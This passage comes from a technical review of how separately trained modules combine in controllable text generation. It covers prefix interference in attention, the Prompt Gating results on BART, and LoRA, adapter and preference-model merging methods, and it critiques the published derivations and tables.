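The following line replaces $\gamma$ with the larger $s_1$ and $s_2$ and treats the result as smaller. That can fail as well. Since $\hat h_1 - \gamma \bar h$ equals $(s_1 - \gamma)\bar h + t_1 \Delta h_1$, the two terms can partly cancel. If $\bar h$ is 1 and $\Delta h_1$ is −1, then with the shares from the table the distance is 0.23 before the replacement and 0.4 after it. The last step is sound again and gives the published bound:

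$$\mathrm{MI} > (t_1 - \alpha)\lVert \Delta h_1 \rVert + (t_2 - \beta)\lVert \Delta h_2 \rVert$$

A small example shows that the bound can be false even when the assumption is true. Suppose the vectors are plain numbers, with the same shares, $\bar h$ is 1 and both offsets are 0.9. Each prefix alone gives 0.96, a shift of 0.04 from the model's own output. The joined prefixes give 0.943. If the jointly trained pair gives 0.91, its shift of 0.09 is more than 0.04 + 0.04, as the assumption requires. The interference is then 0.033, but the bound requires it to be above 0.206.

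The argument is easy to repair. One measures each offset from the model's own output instead of from zero, writing $\delta_i = \Delta h_i - \bar h$. Because the shares sum to one, a single prefix shifts the output by exactly $t_i \delta_i$ and the joined pair shifts it by $\alpha\delta_1 + \beta\delta_2$. The assumption then leads directly to

$$\mathrm{MI} > (t_1 - \alpha)\lVert \delta_1 \rVert + (t_2 - \beta)\lVert \delta_2 \rVert$$

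In the example, this gives 0.023, which is below the true value of 0.033. The repaired version also makes more sense, because a prefix that supplies the same output the head would have produced anyway changes nothing, however large its values, and should not count as a source of interference.

#### How plausible is the assumption?

The repaired bound still depends on the assumption, which is hard to believe as a general rule. Suppose joint training reproduced the full effect of both prefixes at once, as a user would want. The output would then shift by $t_1\delta_1 + t_2\delta_2$, which is never longer than the lengths of the two separate shifts added together. If the separate shifts have lengths 3 and 4 and lie at right angles, the combined shift has length 5, but the assumption requires a length greater than 7. The jointly trained pair would therefore have to overshoot the combined effect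 of the single prefixes every time, and there is no obvious reason why training should cause that.

Joined prefixes can also interfere without any overshoot, by diluting each other. If the full combined effect is the right target, the interference in this head is the length of $(t_1-\alpha)\delta_1 + (t_2-\beta)\delta_2$, which is zero only if the two shortfalls cancel. With the shares above, each prefix delivers 0.286/0.4, or 71%, of the shift it learned, and the interference is the missing 29%.

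The step from one head to a whole attention layer is approximate. The layer multiplies its heads' outputs by a fixed matrix, which Huang and colleagues replace with a single average scaling factor. A matrix can shrink some directions far more than the average, so a guaranteed lower bound would have to use its smallest scaling factor, which may be close to zero. The derivation also covers only one layer. For deeper models, Huang and colleagues say only, in the appendix, that interference might accumulate.

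### Growth through the layers

Huang and colleagues measured this accumulation on the doubly labelled Yelp reviews, computing the average distance between the two sets of hidden states across 12 Transformer layers. With prefixes, the distance built up as each layer inserted its own vectors, whereas soft prompts insert theirs only once. Joining the modules also reduced control much more for prefixes than for soft prompts, which agreed with the distances at the last layer.

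Errors plausibly build up from layer to layer. In the first layer, two joined prefixes receive the kind of input they received in training. The second layer receives the output of a first layer in which both prefixes were active, and neither prefix was trained on input like that. Its own output is then off both because its input is unfamiliar and because two prefixes are acting in it at once, and the same happens in each later layer.

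But the prefixes and soft prompts differed in more than the number of layers. The prefixes had 24 times as many trained parameters, and they act on the model differently. A cleaner test would put the same kind of prefix in four, eight and twelve layers and measure the interference each time. Without such a test, it is reasonable to interpret the data as showing that interference grows with the number of layers carrying prefixes, but the mathematics does not establish this.

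### How Prompt Gating works

Huang and colleagues designed Prompt Gating to limit the influence of separately trained modules. It also changes where the trained vectors enter the model. The method works in BART's encoder, which processes the input before the decoder writes the output.

Each module starts with a written statement, such as "This is a positive review", and 100 trained vectors at the input layer. For a keyword, the written part is the keyword itself, so one module can handle any word a user requests. Position numbers start from 1 in every written statement, so adding a second statement does not change the positions in the first.

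In each encoder layer, the attention step runs as usual. At the 100 positions that belong to module $i$, the method then adds more trained vectors to the result and scales the sum:

$$\tilde A_i = \sigma(G_i) \odot (A_i + P_i)$$

$A_i$ is the output of attention at those positions, $P_i$ holds the added vectors, and $G_i$ holds one trained number for every entry. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each of these numbers into a *gate* between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This step does not apply to positions that hold ordinary text. The feed-forward part of the layer then processes all positions.

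Multiplying out the brackets gives $\sigma(G_i)\odot A_i$ plus a fixed term. The gate can reduce interference through the first term, because $A_i$ contains whatever the module's positions picked up from elsewhere, including from another module, and a gate of 0.3 lets through only 30% of it. Huang and colleagues also found that the gates tended to be smaller in layers where the added vectors were larger, which limited the total.

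The gates, however, are fixed after training, so they cannot close further when a second module is added. The method adds its vectors outside the attention step, but in the next layer the text still attends to the positions of both modules, which compete for attention weight much as two prefixes do. The method also has no mask like *Tailor*'s to stop the modules from attending to each other.

To control two attributes, a user places both modules in the input. Each module has 2.56 million parameters, about as many as the prefixes in the comparison, so any advantage over them isn't due to size. Training takes 4.5 hours per aspect, compared with 3.9 for prefixes, and generation is about equally fast.

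### Results for two aspects

The main test used Yelp reviews with two sentiments and three types of food. Huang and colleagues trained on 30,000 sentences per attribute and generated 375 texts for each of the six combinations. In the table, the change in the average is the difference from using the same modules one at a time.

| Method | Sentiment | Food | Average | Change in average | Perplexity, single | Perplexity, joined |
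|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompts | 48.29 | 48.11 | 48.20 | −7.33 | 47.72 | 40.89 |
| Prefixes | 47.53 | 69.11 | 58.32 | −23.32 | 22.30 | 147.47 |
| *Tailor* | 80.68 | 68.72 | 74.70 | −9.03 | 31.77 | 40.29 |
| Gu and colleagues' joint training | 77.47 | 66.98 | 72.22 | −16.06 | 32.86 | 52.59 |
| Prompt Gating | 84.80 | 75.02 | 79.91 | −9.47 | 21.63 | 21.77 |

Prompt Gating has the best average and by far the lowest perplexity, which hardly changes when two modules are present. Three volunteers also rated it above Gu and colleagues' method on a five-point scale, giving it 4.44 against 3.71 for sentiment, 4.23 against 3.20 for topic, and 4.19 against 3.72 for fluency. They rated GeDi's text lowest on all three. The volunteers' agreement with one another was only modest.

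The result for prefixes is worse than the average suggests. A "negative" prefix alone produced negative text 98.9% of the time, but only 34.1% of the time when joined with a food prefix. With the "positive" prefix, 61.0% of the joined output was positive. The prefixes no longer controlled sentiment, since about two thirds of the texts were positive when the user asked for negative ones, and slightly fewer were positive when the user asked for positive ones.

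Food relevance held up better, at 69%, but this figure is partly misleading. In the samples Huang and colleagues print, the joined prefixes often produced fragments such as "is about Mexican food" followed by broken web links and stray punctuation. These fragments resemble the written instructions used for the attributes. A classifier would presumably label such a text as Mexican, even though it would not pass as a restaurant review.

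The build-up through the layers is the more likely cause of output like this. Dilution alone can't explain it, since two weakened prefixes should leave the text closer to what the model would write by itself. Joined prefixes don't always fail so badly. Qian and colleagues still got fluent text from GPT-2, but their joined prefixes had only ten vectors per layer, whereas Huang and colleagues used 33, in all 36 attention layers of BART. Using longer prefixes in more layers may well have made the difference, although the two experiments also differ in model and data. Wang and colleagues found that lengthening a prefix moved attention patterns further from the original in more recent models.

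#### Why the soft prompts lost so little

Soft prompts have the smallest drop in the table, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the prompts entering the model only once. But these soft prompts also had little accuracy to lose, because even when used alone they produced the requested sentiment only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

One can correct for this by counting only relevance above the guessing rate, which averages 41.7% over two sentiments and three foods. By that measure, the soft prompts lost 53% of their control when joined and the prefixes lost 58%, a much smaller gap than in the raw drops. Prompt Gating lost 20%. These figures are rough, because text generated without any control may not match the guessing rate exactly, but they strengthen the case for gates and weaken the case for inserting vectors only once.

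Soft prompts can still be useful for this task. *Tailor* also uses them, and in the same comparison its single-attribute prompts averaged 83.7%, against 55.5% for the plain ones. Huang and colleagues followed the original work's settings for *Tailor*, so the difference must come from the training settings or the base model. The ranking of methods in the table is therefore less certain than its precise figures make it look.

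### Adding a third and a fourth aspect

Huang and colleagues then added tense (past or present), followed by required keywords. The keyword score is the share of required keywords that appear in the text.

| Method | Aspects | Sentiment | Food | Tense | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 1 | 84.80 | 78.49 | – | – |
| Prefixes | 2 | 47.53 | 69.11 | – | – |
| Prefixes | 3 | 44.91 | 54.38 | 24.49 | – |
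| Prefixes | 4 | 37.33 | 32.51 | 18.82 | 15.47 (printed as 29.55) |
| Prompt Gating | 1 | 95.73 | 83.02 | – | – |
| Prompt Gating | 2 | 84.80 | 75.02 | – | – |
| Prompt Gating | 3 | 76.93 | 62.73 | 62.24 | – |
| Prompt Gating | 4 | 75.32 | 62.52 | 60.05 | 54.50 |

The published table contains an error in the row for four prefixes. Huang and colleagues print a keyword score of 29.55 and an overall average of 15.47, but an average can't be lower than every score that goes into it. Since 29.55 is exactly the mean of the other three scores, most likely someone put it in the keyword column by mistake and 15.47 is the real keyword score. In that case, the average over all four aspects is 26.03. If the printed keyword score is right, the average is 29.55. Prompt Gating's average of 63.10 matches its individual scores and is much higher in either case.

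With four prefixes, food relevance was no better than guessing among three cuisines. Prompt Gating did far better, and adding its fourth module lowered the other three aspects by only 0.2 to 2.2 points each. Huang and colleagues stress this small drop as evidence that their method extends easily. But adding the third module lowered sentiment by 8 points and food by 12, and both fell by about 20 points in going from one aspect to four. It is unclear why the fourth module did so little harm. Perhaps a keyword, which the model can copy from the input, interferes less with sentiment and food than tense does.

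These scores are also averages for each aspect separately. If success on each aspect were independent of the others, only about 30% of Prompt Gating's three-aspect texts would have all the requested attributes.

The third module took 6.3 hours to train and the fourth took 2.0, similar to the times for prefixes. Huang and colleagues could not include joint training in the four-aspect test because Gu and colleagues' method cannot represent an open-ended set of keywords.

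### What the gates contribute

Huang and colleagues removed or moved parts of the method and repeated the two-aspect test.

| Version | Sentiment | Food | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.80 | 75.02 | 21.77 |
| No written statement of categories | 83.60 | 71.89 | 22.00 |
| No sigmoid on the gates | 76.53 | 61.02 | 27.55 |
| Gates after the feed-forward part | 56.71 | 32.49 | 36.74 |

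The written statements matter little compared with the sigmoid, which keeps each gate between 0 and 1. Without the sigmoid, a gate can take any value, so it can amplify what passes through it, and average relevance falls by 11 points to 68.8%. Joined prefixes score 58.3%, so the sigmoid accounts for roughly half of the full method's 21.6-point advantage over them, and other parts of the design account for the rest.

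Moving the gates after the feed-forward part nearly eliminates control. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that gates must act immediately after attention, where the modules interact, and before the feed-forward part processes the mixture. That may be right, but the ablation table gives only the scores for joined modules. A version that could not learn to control even one attribute would also score 57% and 32%. Telling the two explanations apart would require the single-aspect scores for each version.

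### Strength and interference

Limiting interference always risks limiting control, because a module with no effect on the model causes no interference. In the one-head example, suppose each prefix attracts a score of 2 instead of 4. A prefix then gets 25% of the attention when used alone and 20% beside another, so it keeps 80% of its share rather than 71%. But 20% is still less than the 29% that the stronger prefix has after joining.

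Within one head, making a module weaker never increases its influence on the text, even though it reduces the drop from single-aspect control. It does preserve the text's own share, which stays at 60% instead of falling to 43%. That should keep the output fluent and give later layers more familiar inputs. The perplexity figures for Prompt Gating fit this account well. A small drop is therefore not a good target in itself, as the weak soft prompts show, and the relevance and fluency of the joined output matter more.

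Prompt Gating improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from adding a module "will not be zero" and that this limits how many can act at once. They consider this tolerable because users rarely need more than four or five aspects. But in their results, sentiment control already falls from 96% to 75% with four aspects, and a little under half of the requested keywords are missing.

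### Evidence from larger models

BART-large has about 400 million parameters. Researchers have since tested parts of this explanation on larger models, though usually with modules that don't control style or topic.

The redesign by Wang and colleagues, which takes the trained part out of the softmax, removes the competition for attention directly. The output of a head becomes

$$\text{output}(q) = h(q) + \phi(q)^\top M$$

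where $\phi$ is a fixed function of the query and $M$ is a trained matrix. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, this raised accuracy from 21.3% with an ordinary prefix to 71.2% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and from 52.0% to 76.6% on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. If one added a second matrix, neither term would shrink the other or the text's share, so the dilution within a head would vanish. Errors could still build up from layer to layer. The experiments covered one task at a time, so nobody can say from them how well two such modules would work together.

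*Cartridges at Scale* provides the closest large-scale parallel to Huang and colleagues' definition, comparing separately and jointly trained caches of patient records. With all 20 caches loaded, the separately trained ones performed close to guessing, while the jointly trained ones scored only 1.2 points lower than with just the relevant cache loaded. Because 20 caches competed for the same attention in both cases, competition alone can't explain why the separately trained ones failed. Modules can learn to work with a small share of the attention, or to attract it only when they are relevant, provided that training rewards this.

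A trained cache can also disturb a model when it is the only one present. *Cartridges++* (2026) examines how a cache affects questions unrelated to its document, and proposes two remedies: adding unrelated examples to the training data, and using a router to determine whether to load the cache for each question. The router acts as an on/off gate, but unlike the gates in Prompt Gating, it responds to the input. It would help a system that stores many modules and needs one at a time, but it would help less when a user wants negative text about sports, because the sentiment and topic modules must both be active in the same sentence.

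A module's size may matter less than its training. When Eyuboglu and colleagues enlarged a trained cache from 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge unrelated to the cached document, fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%. They trained their caches on varied synthetic conversations, a far richer signal than the single-label sentences used for attribute prefixes. This might explain why pairs of these caches worked together without joint training.

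*Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025) applies gates to attribute control in large language models, using them to weight several LoRA updates according to the aspects requested. This system did 3.0% better at multi-aspect control than a version with a separate LoRA for each aspect. The gain is small next to Prompt Gating's 21.6-point advantage over prefixes on BART, although the tasks and modules differ too much for a direct comparison. The system trains its LoRA updates jointly, so the result does not show whether gates can make separately trained modules work together in a large model.

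## Adding, averaging and joining adapter weights

Adapters and LoRA updates add to the model's computation without taking a share of its attention, so they might combine better than prefixes. Huang and colleagues tested this on translation from German to English. One kind of module let the user require certain keywords, another let the user set the tense, and a third supplied a French version of the sentence as extra knowledge. They trained each module separately and joined them without further training. The brackets show the change from using the same modules one at a time, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

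| Method | Keywords | Tense | Average | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 7.51 | 43.46 | 25.48 (−58.80) | 0.4 (−36.3) |
| Parallel adapters | 48.44 | 67.87 | 58.15 (−29.53) | 21.8 (−15.5) |
| LoRA | 50.79 | 74.16 | 62.47 (−23.65) | 25.0 (−11.2) |
| Soft prompts | 64.64 | 81.12 | 72.88 (−5.18) | 34.2 (−1.2) |
| Prompt Gating | 85.29 | 85.75 | 85.52 (−1.42) | 36.8 (−0.3) |

When used alone, the four types other than soft prompts averaged between 84% and 88%, so the large differences among them come from joining. LoRA and adapters held up better than prefixes, but they still lost a quarter to a third of their accuracy, and the translations got much worse. Soft prompts also look better here than on restaurant reviews, where they gave little control even when used alone. Here they averaged 78% alone and kept 73% when joined.

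### Why exact addition still interferes

With two LoRA updates, a weight matrix becomes

$$W' = W + a_1B_1A_1 + a_2B_2A_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ set the strength of each module. Multiplying by an input $x$ gives $Wx + a_1B_1A_1x + a_2B_2A_2x$. Running the modules side by side and adding their outputs is therefore the same calculation as adding both updates to the weights beforehand, apart from rounding. The second option is faster, and the first makes it easier to swap modules.

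A third option is to stack the factors. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this with two rank-64 updates to an image model. It stacks the two $A$ matrices vertically and places the two $B$ matrices side by side, with each $B$ multiplied by one half. The product is exactly the average of the two updates, with rank 128. Huang and colleagues say they "simply concatenated" their LoRA modules, which presumably means the same stacking with both strengths at 1.

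Stacking also works for parallel adapters. Their non-linear function acts on each number separately, so two adapters of width $r$ are equivalent to one of width $2r$. But because of that function, an adapter can't be folded into $W$. If the adapters run one after the other, the second receives the first one's output, so their order matters.

So within one matrix, each module contributes exactly what it would contribute alone to the same input. The trouble starts at the next step. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and some LoRA set-ups change the matrices for both, including the one that Lorandi and Belz (2026) use in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*. Let module $i$ add $U_i$ to the query matrix and $V_i$ to the key matrix. The score between tokens $x$ and $y$ is then, before scaling,

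$$\big((W_Q + U_1 + U_2)x\big)\cdot\big((W_K + V_1 + V_2)y\big)$$

When multiplied out, this product includes $U_1x \cdot V_2y$ and $U_2x \cdot V_1y$, which match one module's queries with the other's keys. Neither module was trained with such terms present. Later layers also receive input that both modules have altered, as happens with prefixes.

### Averaging the factors makes a different module

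A LoRA file stores $A$ and $B$ separately, so it is tempting to average the two $A$ matrices, average the two $B$ matrices and multiply the results. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works out what this produces for a mixing weight $\lambda$:

$$\lambda^2 B_1A_1 + (1-\lambda)^2 B_2A_2 + \lambda(1-\lambda)(B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

When $\lambda$ is one half, each trained update keeps a quarter of its strength instead of half. The rest of the merged update consists of cross terms, in which one module's $B$ acts on the output of the other's $A$.

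The factors are also partly arbitrary, because different pairs can produce the same update. Suppose $B_1 = 2$ and $A_1 = 3$, while $B_2 = -2$ and $A_2 = -3$. Both modules add 6 to the weight, and so does the average of their updates. But averaging the factors separately makes both zero, so the merged module adds nothing to the weight.

Subtracting the expression above from the true average of the updates leaves a simple error term:

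$$\lambda(1-\lambda)(B_1 - B_2)(A_1 - A_2)$$

The error disappears if the modules share either factor. This is a reason to give the modules the same random start, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did in most experiments in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, which adds LoRA modules factor by factor. Training normally starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values. If the modules start with the same $A$ and it changes little during training, $A_1 - A_2$ stays small. Different random starts made the merged modules only slightly worse.

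Zhang and colleagues justify the shared starting point by assuming that models fine-tuned from it tend to end up in the same low-error region, so points between them should also work. *LoRI* (2025) uses modules whose updates are nearly at right angles to each other, which keeps the cross terms small. Even so, it finds that adding whole updates causes less interference than summing their factors separately and then multiplying the sums.

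### A test on sentiment and topic

Lorandi and Belz compared three ways of merging modules: summing their outputs, averaging their outputs and averaging their factors. They used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with QLoRA, a version of LoRA for models stored at low numerical precision. Each module covered a whole aspect, and a tag in the prompt named the attribute.

When Lorandi and Belz merged three sentiment modules trained on different review datasets, summing their outputs worked best. On Llama 3, it scored 85.7% on average, against 81.0% for averaging the outputs and 80.3% for averaging the factors. On Llama 3.1, the scores were 87.4%, 79.8% and 81.5%. Lorandi and Belz suggest that cross terms may explain why averaging the factors does worse. But summed and averaged outputs contain no cross terms. They differ only in strength, here by a factor of three, and their scores are still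 5 to 8 points apart, so strength apparently matters more than cross terms in this test.

Merging a sentiment module with a topic module is harder. The table shows how often a text had both requested attributes. Guessing among the eight combinations would give 12.5%.

| Modules | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.22 | 19.95 | 20.43 |
| Sentiment only | 25.66 | 26.44 | 21.47 |
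| Topic only | 22.64 | 23.95 | 26.06 |
| Both, outputs summed | 23.85 | 26.76 | 25.53 |
| Both, outputs averaged | 22.32 | 25.89 | 22.73 |
| Both, factors averaged | 22.85 | 24.43 | 26.24 |

On every model, one module alone did about as well as the best merge. Lorandi and Belz call the composability of these modules "astonishing", which fits their results within one aspect but hardly fits these. The test was severe, since many of the openings were complete image captions, which leave little choice of topic, and the prompts carried two tags where training had used one. But even on short neutral openings, Llama 3 reached 35.6% with the summed modules and 37.1% with the sentiment module alone.

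The results for averaged factors also look wrong. On all three models, the merged module's sentiment scores on two sets of caption openings match those of the topic module alone to two decimal places. Six such matches are very unlikely to be chance. Either the merged module was behaving like the topic module, or someone copied the figures into the wrong row. This doesn't affect the comparison between summing and averaging outputs.

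### Subtracting an unwanted behavior

Zhang and colleagues also use arithmetic to remove an attribute. They train a LoRA module on toxic text and subtract its update from the model. To do this, they reverse the sign of $B$ only, because reversing both factors would leave the product $BA$ unchanged.

In one experiment, an adapter for the large version of GPT-2 was trained on online comments with high toxicity scores. With the adapter added, 34.3% of 1,000 generated sentences were toxic. With it subtracted, 0.1% were toxic, compared with 5.8% for plain GPT-2. The model with the adapter subtracted predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as plain GPT-2, with a perplexity of 16.67 compared with 16.44.

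Subtraction works as intended only if the reversed update reduces toxicity and changes little else. A module trained on toxic comments has presumably also learned the general style of online comments, so subtracting it should push the model away from that style too. Testing the model on Wikipedia articles is a poor way to detect this damage because they aren't written like online comments.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the method on Alpaca-LoRA, a version of the 2023 model LLaMA that follows instructions. They trained it further on toxic answers and subtracted 0.4 times the resulting change in its weights. On 100 toxic instructions, toxic answers fell from 20% to 6%, and GPT-4's helpfulness rating rose from 6.85 to 7.13. On 100 ordinary instructions, the rating fell from 7.87 to 7.63. They did not combine the subtraction with a sentiment or topic module, so it is unknown whether toxicity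 would stay low if other updates were added.

### Trimming and sign conflicts

If one module raises a weight by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.3, averaging leaves a rise of 0.1, which is smaller than either change. Averaging 0.5 with a meaningless change of 0.01 also cuts the useful change nearly in half. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, try to prevent both losses. Their method has three steps:

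1. Keep the largest changes in each module, typically the top 20%, and set the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the non-zero changes that have this sign, then scale the result and add it to the original model.

In both examples the merged change is 0.5. In Yadav and colleagues' tests on eleven tasks, trimming a model to its largest 20% of changes left its performance about the same. Sign conflicts remained after trimming, even between two models, and became more common as the number of merged models increased.

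The method assumes that large changes are the important ones and that each weight can be settled separately. With two attribute modules, the second step favors the larger change in every conflict, so a strongly trained topic module could override a weaker sentiment module almost everywhere. Outside attribute control, *Model Merging Does Not Require Uniform LoRA Ranks* (2026) similarly reports that trimming and sign selection push the lower-rank module out of the merged result when LoRA modules have different ranks.

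Flipping the signs of both LoRA factors, $A$ and $B$, leaves their product unchanged, so the signs within each factor mean little unless the modules share a starting point. Comparing signs in the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ is safer, although the trimmed result is then usually no longer low-rank. Yadav and colleagues' test on small add-ons used (IA)³, which rescales activations with trained vectors, so it doesn't establish how well the method suits LoRA.

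### Soups of preferences

Helpfulness, brevity and factual accuracy are also properties of text, but researchers usually train for them with preferences instead of labelled sentences. A reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score higher. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one set of LoRA weights on LLaMA-7B for each reward and then mixed the finished weights:

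$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

A user who cares more about factuality than completeness in a summary can change $\lambda$ without further training. Combining the rewards before training would require a new model for every weighting.

Rame and colleagues state two assumptions. The first is *linear mode connectivity*, which here means that the mixture scores at least as high on each reward $R_k$ as the mixture of the separate scores:

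$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The second is that the mixtures are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other weights reachable by the same training would improve one reward without lowering another. Both hold approximately if the fine-tuned weights stay close together and the rewards are quadratic functions with compatible curvature.

The first assumption can hold even when mixing modules weakens attribute control. Suppose a "negative" module gives 90% negative text and a "sports" module, which ignores sentiment, gives 50%. An equal mixture that gives 70% negative text satisfies the inequality, yet this is 20 points lower than the "negative" module alone. Gu and colleagues saw a drop of about that size with prefixes.

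In Rame and colleagues' experiments, the mixtures came close to the models trained on combined rewards. The researchers measured the area between each set of trade-offs and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for the mixtures and 0.340 for combined training. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the mixtures and 1.186 for combined training. The rewards did not always conflict much, though. For the assistant task, all the reward models scored answers on adequacy and differed mainly in how they were built.

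In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) chose three pairs of conflicting preferences: answers could be for a schoolchild or a specialist, brief or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained one model for each of the six preferences, then averaged three at a time, one from each pair, to cover all eight combinations. Their main comparison was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences written in the prompt.

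With ties excluded, GPT-4 preferred the soup to the jointly trained model in 53.0% of comparisons, but human raters preferred it in only 43.8%. Both preferred the soup to plain prompting, GPT-4 in 55.0% of comparisons and human raters in 62.5%. An answer that was better on two preferences and worse on the third counted as a win, so a soup could score well while regularly failing on one attribute.

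### Choosing the mixing weights

Zhang and colleagues tuned one mixing weight on held-out data, and they mention earlier methods that train an extra module to fuse the outputs of several adapters. LoraHub, which Lorandi and Belz cite, searches for a weight for each LoRA module without computing gradients. All of these methods need examples of the task the merged model should perform, and hardly anyone has examples of negative, non-toxic sports text.

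To get around this, Rame and colleagues sample many values of $\lambda$ for their soups, generate text with each and keep the value whose text scores best on the user's reward. Attribute classifiers could serve as the reward, and searching over two or three numbers takes little compute. However, the search can't help if no mixture works well, and errors in the classifiers would affect which weights it picks.

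### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

The largest comparison of merging methods on preference data is by Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* They trained separate versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on preference data for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and some combinations of these. They compared 12 ways of merging models with training one model on a mixture of all the data. They trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, so the results bear on merging in general rather than on adapters in particular. The table shows the average percentage gain over the original model across the three qualities.

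| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best data mixture | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Plain average | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| Rewarded soup | 9.60 | −0.16 |
| TIES | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| TSVM | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 3.36 |

TSVM splits each layer's update into its main directions and makes the directions from different models perpendicular before adding them. Yang, Jin and colleagues' own method, RESM, also reduces the influence of noisy changes and chooses how many directions to keep in each layer. Only more elaborate methods like these clearly beat mixing the data on both models. Plain averages and soups did not, and TIES did worse than the best data mixture on both models.

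The Llama gains also come mostly from one test. RESM's 14.97 is the average of gains of 1.4% for helpfulness, 8.8% for honesty and 34.7% for harmlessness. Nearly all of the harmlessness gain comes from OR-Bench, a test of how the model handles refusals, where the score rose from 27.0 to 69.3. On the other harmlessness test, SaladBench, the merged model scored slightly below the original.

Some of the conflict existed before any merging. Training Mistral for honesty lowered harmlessness by 5.2%, and training it for harmlessness lowered honesty by 5.1%. No merging method restored Mistral's honesty to its original level.

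#### What similar directions reveal

Researchers often try to predict interference from the *cosine similarity* of two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. The evidence for this is inconsistent. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) finds moderate positive similarity between its updates for helpfulness and harmlessness, and uses it to explain why adding both involves only a mild trade-off. *Personality Vector* (2025) finds similarities above 0.3 among updates for high and low values of five personality traits, and uses them to explain why merging five traits weakens control of each.

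Both explanations could be right if what the updates share differs between the two cases. Helpful and harmless answers may share real qualities, such as clarity. The personality updates, even those for opposite values of a trait, all train the model to hold a conversation in character. Adding five of them would add that shared part five times and leave the differences between traits relatively small. Cosine similarity alone can't distinguish these cases.

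*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) forces LoRA updates to be strictly perpendicular while the model runs, and finds that this does not give separate control over their semantic effects either. This is not surprising, because attention multiplies queries by keys, so two updates can have no overlap in the weights and still affect the same attention scores.

Two newer methods change the training to make the merging assumptions more nearly true. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains on a linear approximation of the model around its starting weights, where the effects of two updates add up. Mixing its updates for helpfulness and verbosity generally gave a wider and smoother range of trade-offs than ordinary preference training. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) trains one module per reward, merges them and starts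 the next round from the result, which should keep the modules close together. But every round involves all the rewards, so adding a new one later takes more than training a single module.

Neither method can remove a conflict between the preferences themselves. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) measures that conflict before training by checking whether the more helpful answer in each pair is also the better one on a second objective. Where it isn't, even a perfect merge can improve on one objective only by doing worse on the other.

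## Searching a shared space for text with every attribute

Merging prefixes, adapters or whole sets of weights starts from modules that are already trained, one for each attribute. Gu and colleagues argue that this causes problems, because a module trained on thousands of negative reviews learns what those reviews have in common and so, in effect, steers generation toward the centre of negative text. Combining it with a "sports" module steers generation toward a point between the two centres, where there may be no negative sports text.

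Suppose an encoder turns each sentence into a single number. Five negative sentences get the values A = {0, 0, 1, 1, 5}, and five sports sentences get B = {5, 6, 6, 6, 7}. The averages are 1.4 and 6, so the midpoint is 3.7, where no sentence lies. The sets share only the value 5, which is typical of neither. If both sets were symmetrical, equally wide and overlapping, the midpoint would fall inside the overlap. Here it falls outside because A is skewed, with four values at 0 or 1 and only one at 5.

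This account simplifies what modules do. When prefixes are joined, each attention head mixes them in proportions that change from token to token, rather than averaging two points in an encoding space. The argument is therefore a hypothesis about why combined modules fail, alongside dilution and the build-up of errors through the layers. To test it, Gu and colleagues built a space in which they could choose either the midpoint or the region where the attributes overlap, and compare the resulting text.

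### Building the space

The system is an autoencoder, which compresses a sentence and then tries to reproduce it. For each training sentence $X_i$, it does the following:

1. BERT, a model that reads text but doesn't write it, computes a vector for every token. Their average is the encoding $\mathcal{H}_i$, a point with 768 coordinates.
2. The system adds a little random noise $\varepsilon_i$, scaled by $\lambda = 0.001$, so that a slightly different point will still give sensible text.
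3. A feed-forward network turns the result into a prefix of 20 keys and 20 values for each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. That is 983,040 numbers.
4. The frozen GPT-2 receives the prefix and tries to reproduce $X_i$.

Training adjusts the encoder and the feed-forward network, but not GPT-2. The *reconstruction loss* penalises the system for making the original sentence unlikely:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\sum_i \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(X_i \mid \mathrm{Prefix}_i), \qquad \mathrm{Prefix}_i = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathcal{H}_i + \lambda\varepsilon_i)$$

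This ties points in the space to actual text. By itself, though, it could produce a space arranged by sentence length or vocabulary. The *attribute classification loss* makes the encoder arrange sentences by attribute as well. Each aspect $t$ has a small classifier $p_{\pi_t}$, trained along with the encoder, that has to recover the known label from the encoding:

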